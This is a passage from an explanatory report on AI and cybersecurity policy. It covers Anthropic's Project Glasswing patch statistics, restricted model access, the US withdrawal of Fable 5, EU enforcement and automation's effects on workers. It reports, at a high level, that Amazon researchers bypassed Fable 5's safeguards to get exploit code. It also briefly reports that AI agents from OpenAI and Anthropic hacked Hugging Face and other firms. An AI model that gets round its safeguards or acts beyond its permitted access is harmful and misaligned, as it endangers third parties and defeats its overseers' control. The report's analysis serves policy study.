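Anthropic has published no total for how many of these flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see what companies like Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. This patching is therefore the hardest part of the project to check, though it probably did the most good.

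By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. If the same share held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

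| What the figures cover | Date (2026) | Found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' software, serious flaws | May | Over 10,000 | Not applicable | No total published |
| Partners' software, all severities | July | At least 129,000 | Not applicable | No total published |
| Open source, serious flaws | 22 May | About 3,900 (estimate) | 530 | 75 |
| Open source, all severities | 22 May | 23,019 candidates | 1,596 | 97 |
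| Open source, all severities | 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for all severities come from Anthropic's public dashboard, which a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted at the time. The November figures come from the version of the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

A week later, the security firm VulnCheck gave a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual flaws. Anthropic had marked only 217 of the flaws as fixed, 15 more than in early September. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), it had reported another 4,866 that it had not marked as fixed.

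The dashboard shows that maintainers had patched 629 of the roughly 5,090 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 12%. The ledger shows 217 patched, or 4%, for almost the same set of flaws, but it is probably out of date. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of publicly known flaws, to Anthropic.

VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than either figure. Security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, and maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws nobody has told them about. The comparison does reveal a bottleneck at Anthropic, which had reported to maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings the firms had confirmed as real. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers wouldn't fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

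Anthropic has sent maintainers a further 3,225 findings without an outside check, and it now offers a tool, OSS Scanner, that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up. Skipping review is faster but leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of these unreviewed reports. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. These results show how much work review saves maintainers, but they don't disprove Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, because that figure covers only findings that a security firm has reviewed.

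### How fast do the repairs go?

In the May figures, maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws in the six weeks or so after the launch, about 50 a month. At that pace they would patch 300 in six months, or 8% of the estimated 3,900, and would need six and a half years to patch them all.

There were good reasons to expect faster patching. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, so maintainers had had little time for the latest reports, and most of the usual 90-day deadline remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. But Anthropic also described a real shortage of capacity, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

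The November dashboard allows a rough check of the projection. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched another 532 flaws of all severities, or about 100 a month, compared with about 65 a month before that. In May, 77% of patches were for serious flaws. If that share stayed the same, maintainers had patched about 490 serious flaws by early November, compared with the projected 340 or so. The projection was too pessimistic, but 490 is only an eighth of 3,900. Over the same period, Claude models flagged almost 15,000 new candidates.

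A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and a bad patch can introduce another flaw. The Hacker News cites warnings from the security companies 1Password and Veracode that patches written by AI can do this.

The AI's limits don't seem to be the main reason for the slow pace. In the three weeks after Claude Security first became available, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, with a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas volunteers usually have to handle reports about open-source software. The comparison is rough because the flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix, but it suggests that having staff responsible for the code matters more than having the best model.

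### Did the head start prevent any attacks?

Finding a flaw first helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it too. Let *o* be the share of the flaws attackers would find that defenders have already found. Let *q* be the share of those that defenders repair, and users update, before attackers get a similar model. The head start then removes

*o* × *q*

of the attackers' supply. Suppose that *o* is 60%. If defenders complete 12% of the repairs in time, attackers lose only 7% of their flaws, but if defenders complete 80%, attackers lose 48%.

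Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This growing overlap makes each repair more valuable but leaves less time to complete it. Anthropic reports each flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes the details later. From January 2027, it will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. The shorter deadline should make companies with security staff move faster, but attackers may be able to read about a flaw before an overworked volunteer has patched it. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

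The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws more than once. VulnCheck mistakenly thought it was a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. VulnCheck has better evidence of overlap from several flaws that maintainers seem to have patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Repairs like these were not a result of Project Glasswing.

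The number of flaws removed is also an imperfect measure of safety, because partial repairs help much more against attacks that need several flaws than against attacks that need only one. If any one of five flaws would let an attacker into a system, and defenders have an 80% chance of fixing each, they have only a 33% chance of shutting the attacker out. But some attacks need several flaws in sequence, like one that Mythos Preview built against Linux. If an attack needs three flaws and defenders have a 50% chance of fixing each, they have an 87.5% chance of stopping it.

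Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%. The usual share is around 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The low share could mean that these flaws are not very useful to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or that a head start for defenders worked, because attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has repaired it. Many of the flaws are also new, so attackers have had little time to use them. At the usual rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442, so the difference is only about four flaws.

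The lack of a disaster is similarly hard to interpret. Interconnects pointed out in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Defenders might have fixed the most dangerous flaws in time. Criminals might also be slow to adopt new tools, or might have used the model without anyone noticing, since victims rarely know which model an attacker used.

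To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what would have happened without Project Glasswing. There is no obvious comparison group, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software is unusually important, which also makes them unusually attractive targets. But researchers could estimate the overlap directly by giving GLM-5.3 the versions of programs from before April 2026 and counting how many of the repaired flaws it finds and can exploit. The ledger would help, because it contains a dated digital fingerprint of each flaw, which can later be used to check that Anthropic had found the flaw by that date.

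That experiment would show which attacks had become impossible, but not which ones someone would have attempted. To learn that, Anthropic could choose at random which of several similar open-source projects to scan first, since it can't review everything at once and some have to wait anyway. But if attackers normally exploit 1.4% of flaws and early scanning halves that, researchers would need about 3,300 flaws in each group to detect the difference reliably. Until someone runs that second experiment, the best evidence that the head start helped is that it led to many repairs in important software. It is reasonable to infer that it also stopped attacks, but nobody has measured this.

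### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI has chosen to give more defenders access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 enhanced for security work (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*). OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration". The programme accepts independent security professionals as well as vetted companies, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. The programme is closer to Manage Access than to Deny by Default.

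A wider programme helps more defenders but is more likely to let in an attacker. If vetting wrongly admits one applicant in 1,000, the chance that at least one member is an attacker is 5% with 50 members and over 99% with 5,000. OpenAI keeps graduated safeguards in place to limit the damage one bad member can do. A narrow programme has risks too, because a small group with access to a powerful model is an obvious target for spies and thieves. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted access works only if the developer, its contractors and every partner can protect the model.

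Widening a programme may add members who each protect fewer people. A repair by Microsoft reaches hundreds of millions of computers, while a hospital that checks its own network protects only itself. But Microsoft can't fix a hospital's weak passwords or badly configured equipment, so a defence limited to large software companies will miss many problems. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach with the tiers it introduced in October. It is hard to say which company's early choice did more good, because they gave different models to different people.

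### Access without staff, tools or money

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that early access will be wasted unless defenders also have staff, money and suitable tools. They compare early access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few old people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended.

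Ee and Kraprayoon are mainly concerned about hospitals, water companies and ports. These organisations run essential systems but often have old equipment and can't afford to compete with banks for security experts. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that they got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce, and AI is making them less so. Even good patches can be hard for these organisations to install. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world, so a hospital has reason to test an update before installing it on machines that run all day.

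They propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would decide which defenders need help first. Developers, security firms and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools that a water company could use, and test them on digital copies of its control systems. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site. The US health research agency ARPA-H already has a smaller programme, which is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospital systems.

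The Glasswing figures support their diagnosis, since finding flaws became much easier while maintainers and reviewers could not keep up. In terms of the formula, they want governments to raise *q*, and the open-source results suggest that doing so would bring most of the unused benefit. There is less evidence for their remedy, since nobody has tried it on this scale, and training enough engineers could take longer than the months for which a capability stays restricted. Ee and Kraprayoon are also defending their own idea, since they helped write the 2025 IAPS report on differential access.

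Critics complain that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. The June expansion partly addressed this by adding organisations from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as water and healthcare. Even then, the project had only about 200 members, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Foreign defenders benefit when an American company repairs software they use, but they get no such help with software used mainly in their own country unless someone there has access to the model.

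Price can exclude small defenders too. Mythos Preview cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who want developers to offer cheaper models that are good enough for routine security work. They also point out that patching everything is often impractical for a hospital or power company. Such an organisation may do better to patch the few flaws that attackers are using and protect the rest in other ways, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet. A model that finds more flaws doesn't help it decide which ones to patch.

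Anthropic has responded with money as well as access. In August it announced a further $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Credits can pay for an AI model to draft a patch, but not for a maintainer's salary. The cash Anthropic gave at the launch was only 4% of the value of the credits it promised.

### When the weakness is in the mathematics

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that is harder to handle than an ordinary software flaw. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, each company was testing unreleased models when it separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods.

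Here the companies are restricting knowledge as well as a model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could send the details of each flaw to the people who maintain the program. But cryptographic algorithms are built into so many programs and devices that telling all of their makers about the weaknesses would amount to publishing them. Defenders can still act without the details by switching to the newer US "post-quantum" standards. These were designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

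The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency and the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check that judgement while the methods stay secret. The methods may not stay secret for long, since two companies found weaknesses independently and others are building similar models. Defenders may need years to replace old equipment. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, replacing the equipment will not protect messages that a spy has already copied.

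Governments that are told first may be attackers as well as defenders. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch, but it also intercepts foreign communications. An agency with both jobs can use the same warning to protect its own country's secrets and to read other countries' secrets. Britain learned of the weaknesses from the United States, but a country without such an ally may have to wait for the public announcement.

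## Who decides on access and release, and at what cost?

Until June 2026, AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. Anthropic, for example, chose the members of Project Glasswing. Within four weeks that summer, US officials caused Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide and approved the first customers for OpenAI's newest model.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", which have especially advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model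 to other "trusted partners", which officials help choose. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model.

The framework gives the government access first and selected defenders second. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Under one clause, nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without some authority from Congress.

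### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

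The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as told by David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after it refused.

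Anthropic described the same technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair it. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no company can make safeguards that resist every bypass, and that if a bypass this narrow justified a recall, almost nobody could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism.

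Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at Stanford and an AI security company, objected that comparable capability was already public. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

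Anthropic's later tests support him. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If attackers could do the same with other models, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them.

The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, though. Officials may have worried about what else a bypass could unlock in a model that Anthropic considered better than any other at exploiting flaws. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a method that would unlock a wide range of attacks and had not found one. The Commerce Department gave no details of a broader danger in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had stronger evidence.

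### GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable 5

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but it also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases. It added that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

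That same day, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. The government therefore kept some influence over Anthropic's later models after dropping the licence requirement.

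Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the dispute continued to inconvenience users after the models came back.

On 8 July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, treats this as the point when government approval became an established practice. Conner argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step created a licensing system. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

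This is persuasive about June, but two cases in one month are weak evidence of how officials treat later models. Better evidence is hard to get because the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

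The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to learn the framework's contents, its legal basis and which companies were taking part, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the White House declined in November to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some companies have read them, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows the rules can design its next model to meet them without the guesswork a small company faces.

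### What can each authority order?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

It is doubtful whether typing a question into a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see a model's weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January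 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Export law fits the weights themselves much better. But customers of Fable 5 never receive the weights, so export controls on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

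Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

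| Authority | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for exports, immediately and by private letter | Using a model over the internet may not be an export |
| US officials under the June order | Test a model before release and help choose its first users | The developer has to agree, at least formally |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, restrict them in the EU and fine developers | It has no power over use outside the EU, and lawyers dispute the law's reach |

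The Commission's first test concerns AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was investigating by October. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which might include the companies' internal tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

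Neither authority can recall published weights. The American framework doesn't try to cover open models, which Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes as a hands-off approach. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at particular points in the supply chain.

### Extraordinary intervention or resilience?

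The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned against this kind of intervention before Trump signed his order. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of expected harm. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses. And it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

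In its order against Fable 5, the Commerce Department acted on expected harm, restricted Anthropic and its customers instead of attackers, and did so by secret letter. European regulators can also restrict AI companies and their customers instead of attackers, sometimes because of expected harm, but their powers come from a law that elected representatives debated and passed. Kapoor and Narayanan rated voluntary testing before release, then still a rumour, as relatively mild. They thought it could give defenders useful time if officials did it well.

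Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. When worms did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, companies improved their software, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

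They also argue that society has already adapted to superhuman tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly a defensive tool.

The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring than it seems. A fuzzer usually finds a crash, which a highly skilled person must then turn into an attack. In the Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 cheaply did that second step too. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time.

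The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were replying to, draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts their view that AI has so far affected jobs and growth much as an ordinary technology would. He is more worried about misuse, because AI can develop new abilities that even its developers did not foresee, possibly in several dangerous fields at once. He thinks this could force governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. A hospital can't easily prepare for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, but a delay in release protects it even before anyone has worked out a defence.

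Resilience is also slow to build, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing showed. Part of the reason, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at, whereas the president can restrict a company acting alone. If the resilience they recommend won't be ready for years, temporary restriction is better than leaving the systems they worry about exposed.

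They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about what happens when a few months' delay is no longer enough. They expect governments that rely on restriction to demand more and more of it, including licences for each new model, limits on open weights and perhaps limits on researchers' travel. They reasonably ask supporters where they would stop, and complain that Thompson remains vague about this. Supporters could answer by tying each restriction to a particular defence, such as giving hospitals three months to install a fix, and ending it on a fixed date whether or not the hospitals have finished.

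### The costs of restricted access

Most users lost little in June. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and the public waited about 12 days for GPT-5.6. The loss was more serious for the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. A measure meant to prevent cyberattacks cut off their access. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of partners.

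Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies and officials say. If only 20 unnamed customers have a model, independent researchers can't test its safeguards. They may also hesitate to report a weakness in a public model if a report could lead the government to shut it down. Anthropic has proposed judging each safeguard bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but Anthropic is writing this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have their own models or investments to protect.

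An administration can also use the power to restrict a model against its political opponents. Conner imagines one secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank whose politics are very different from Conner's, similarly argues that even a well-meant choke point will become a tool for whichever administration inherits it.

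In June there were grounds to doubt the government's motives. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over whether the company was a national security risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell concern about safety from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were also worried about cyberattacks. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order that made it lose every customer of its best models.

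Foreign users are the most exposed to these decisions because they have no vote in the country that makes them. The British defence think tank RUSI notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the executive order gives the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. The approvals of 26 June also put American organisations ahead of foreign ones. A hospital in Lisbon that depends on an American model now has to consider that the US government could cut off its access overnight.

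The hospital could choose a Chinese open-weight model instead. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and promoted it as available without borders. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so at most it adjusted the timing or advertising in response, although Lawfare presents the release as the market's reply. Still, American companies and officials can't control access for customers who switch to open-weight models, so heavy use of access restrictions makes them less effective.

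### Can society use a lever that so few people hold?

The one real advantage of concentrated control is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, whereas the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation four months after it gained its powers. Open-weight models are about half a year behind on cybersecurity, so a four-month process would use up most of the time that a restriction could gain.

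Even if a few officials can act quickly, society has control over access and release only if people outside the government know the rules, are told the reasons for decisions and have some way to reverse a bad one. The American arrangements largely fail to meet the first two conditions, and the third depends on courts that hear a case only after the models have gone. Europe's law is public, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission can use it in time.

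Congress could let the government act quickly and still hold it accountable. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free speech protections into any system that licenses weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. An order restricting a model could still take effect at once, but the government would have to defend it within days.

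Under such rules, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge in June what Fable 5 gave attackers that Haiku 4.5 did not. If it had good evidence, it could have kept the restriction and persuaded many of its critics; otherwise, defenders could have regained access to Mythos 5 within a week.

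## Can policy change who gains and who loses from AI?

Rules on access determine who may use an AI model, but not who earns money from it. A government that wants workers to gain can try to influence whether companies develop and adopt tools that assist workers or tools that replace them. It can also let companies automate as they like, then share out the proceeds through taxes, benefits or public ownership.

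### Tools that assist and tools that replace

The same model can often either help a worker or do the worker's job. In a call centre, it can suggest replies to a human agent or answer the customer itself. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer support agents who received suggested replies resolved about 14% more problems an hour, and that novices gained most.

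A tool that assists workers can still reduce the number of jobs. If each customer support agent resolves 14% more problems and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs 12% fewer agents. Employment stays level only if the company uses the savings to offer more support or gives its agents new work.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers. He changed his mind after seeing what happened to Britain's handloom weavers, as MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts. Spinning machines initially helped the weavers by making yarn cheaper. Then the power loom took over the weaving itself, and the weavers' wages and working conditions got worse.

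Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain. They argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related industries. Even then, they think wages are unlikely to rise much unless workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. A review published by the IMF (2023) of their earlier book, *Power and Progress*, reports that they consider worker organisation the most important step towards shared prosperity.

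Some critics accept that institutions mattered but disagree about how. *Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu & Simon Johnson*, a review in Open Letters Review, argues that British institutions improved by granting fewer privileges to elites and more freedom to workers. It finds no sign that governments of the time steered inventors towards machines that suited workers. This is a good objection to the idea that history supports steering. It is a weaker objection to the argument about bargaining power, because the freedom to form a union was one of the freedoms workers gained. Britain banned unions until 1824, and lifting the ban was a liberal reform that also helped workers demand higher pay.

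City Journal notes that Acemoglu and Johnson credit the unions of the late nineteenth century with much of the rise in wages after 1840. Wages began to rise decades before those unions, so the unions can't have started the rise, although they may have helped it continue.

Other critics doubt that anyone should discourage automation. The reviewer in Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* points out that he wrote without a secretary or a typist, and few people would want to give up word processors to bring typists' jobs back. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economist Noah Smith was also unconvinced that innovation needs steering away from automation. An official in 1980 would have struggled to predict which office software would destroy good jobs and which would create them.

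Governments already influence the direction of technology, often without meaning to. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software, so a company may replace a worker with a machine that does the job no better. They estimated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. A government could correct this tax imbalance without predicting which inventions will help workers.

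### Robots in America and Germany

Two studies make it possible to compare the effects of similar industrial robots in the United States and Germany. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets) from 1990 to 2007. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014.

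Neither team had a count of the robots in each place, so they estimated it from local industries. In the German study, the predicted increase in robots per worker in region *r* is

Σⱼ (*E*ⱼᵣ / *E*ᵣ) × (Δ*N*ⱼ / *E*ⱼ).

Here *E*ⱼᵣ / *E*ᵣ is the share of the region's workers in industry *j*, and Δ*N*ⱼ / *E*ⱼ is the number of robots the industry added nationally for each of its workers. If a fifth of a region's workers make cars, and carmakers add 100 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the region's predicted increase is 20 robots per thousand workers.

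An industry might also buy robots because its sales are growing quickly, and that growth would hide the jobs that robots destroy. To avoid this, both teams used robot adoption in other rich countries, which should reflect improvements in robots more than local conditions.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Extra robots per thousand workers | About 1 | About 4.6 |
| All local jobs, per extra robot | About 6 fewer | No detectable change |
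| Manufacturing jobs | The largest losses | About 1.7 fewer per extra robot |
| Other jobs | Fewer in construction, retail and personal services | About 2 more per extra robot, mainly in services to businesses |
| Local wages | 0.77% lower for each extra robot per thousand workers | No detectable change |

The American figure of six jobs includes those lost in shops and building firms when factory workers had less to spend, but it leaves out benefits that spread across the country, such as cheaper goods. Including those benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, and that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%. They are less sure of these national figures, which depend on a model of how local economies trade with each other.

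Germany had no overall job loss, but the effects differed between workers. The decline in factory work mostly affected young people, who started their careers in services instead. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different occupation. Their average earnings barely changed over 20 years, but machine operators in an industry with many new robots (at the 75th percentile) earned less than those in an industry with few (at the 25th). The total difference over the period was about 41% of one year's pay.

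### How much did labour institutions matter?

A summary of the German research published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, attributes the greater job security largely to unions and works councils, elected bodies that represent a plant's workers. Dauth and colleagues tested part of this explanation by splitting the regions by union membership. Each extra robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.26% where unions were stronger and by 0.75% where they were weaker. That is very roughly one job lost per robot, compared with two or three.

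The margins of error are so wide that the true effects may not differ, and Dauth and colleagues warn that the two groups of regions may differ in other ways. Even at face value, the difference of one or two jobs per robot between those groups is a small part of the gap of about six between the countries. The researchers consider the growth in German service jobs the key difference between the countries, and they don't attribute it to unions. That growth was concentrated where carmakers added robots, so Germany's large car exports may be part of the explanation. But a comparison within Germany leaves out the effect of institutions that the whole country shares, such as its employment law and apprenticeships. Labour institutions probably explain some of the difference between the countries, but how much is unknown.

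Better evidence comes from individual workplaces. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each worker in a plant that installed robots with a similar worker in a plant without them. Workers in any German plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules it.

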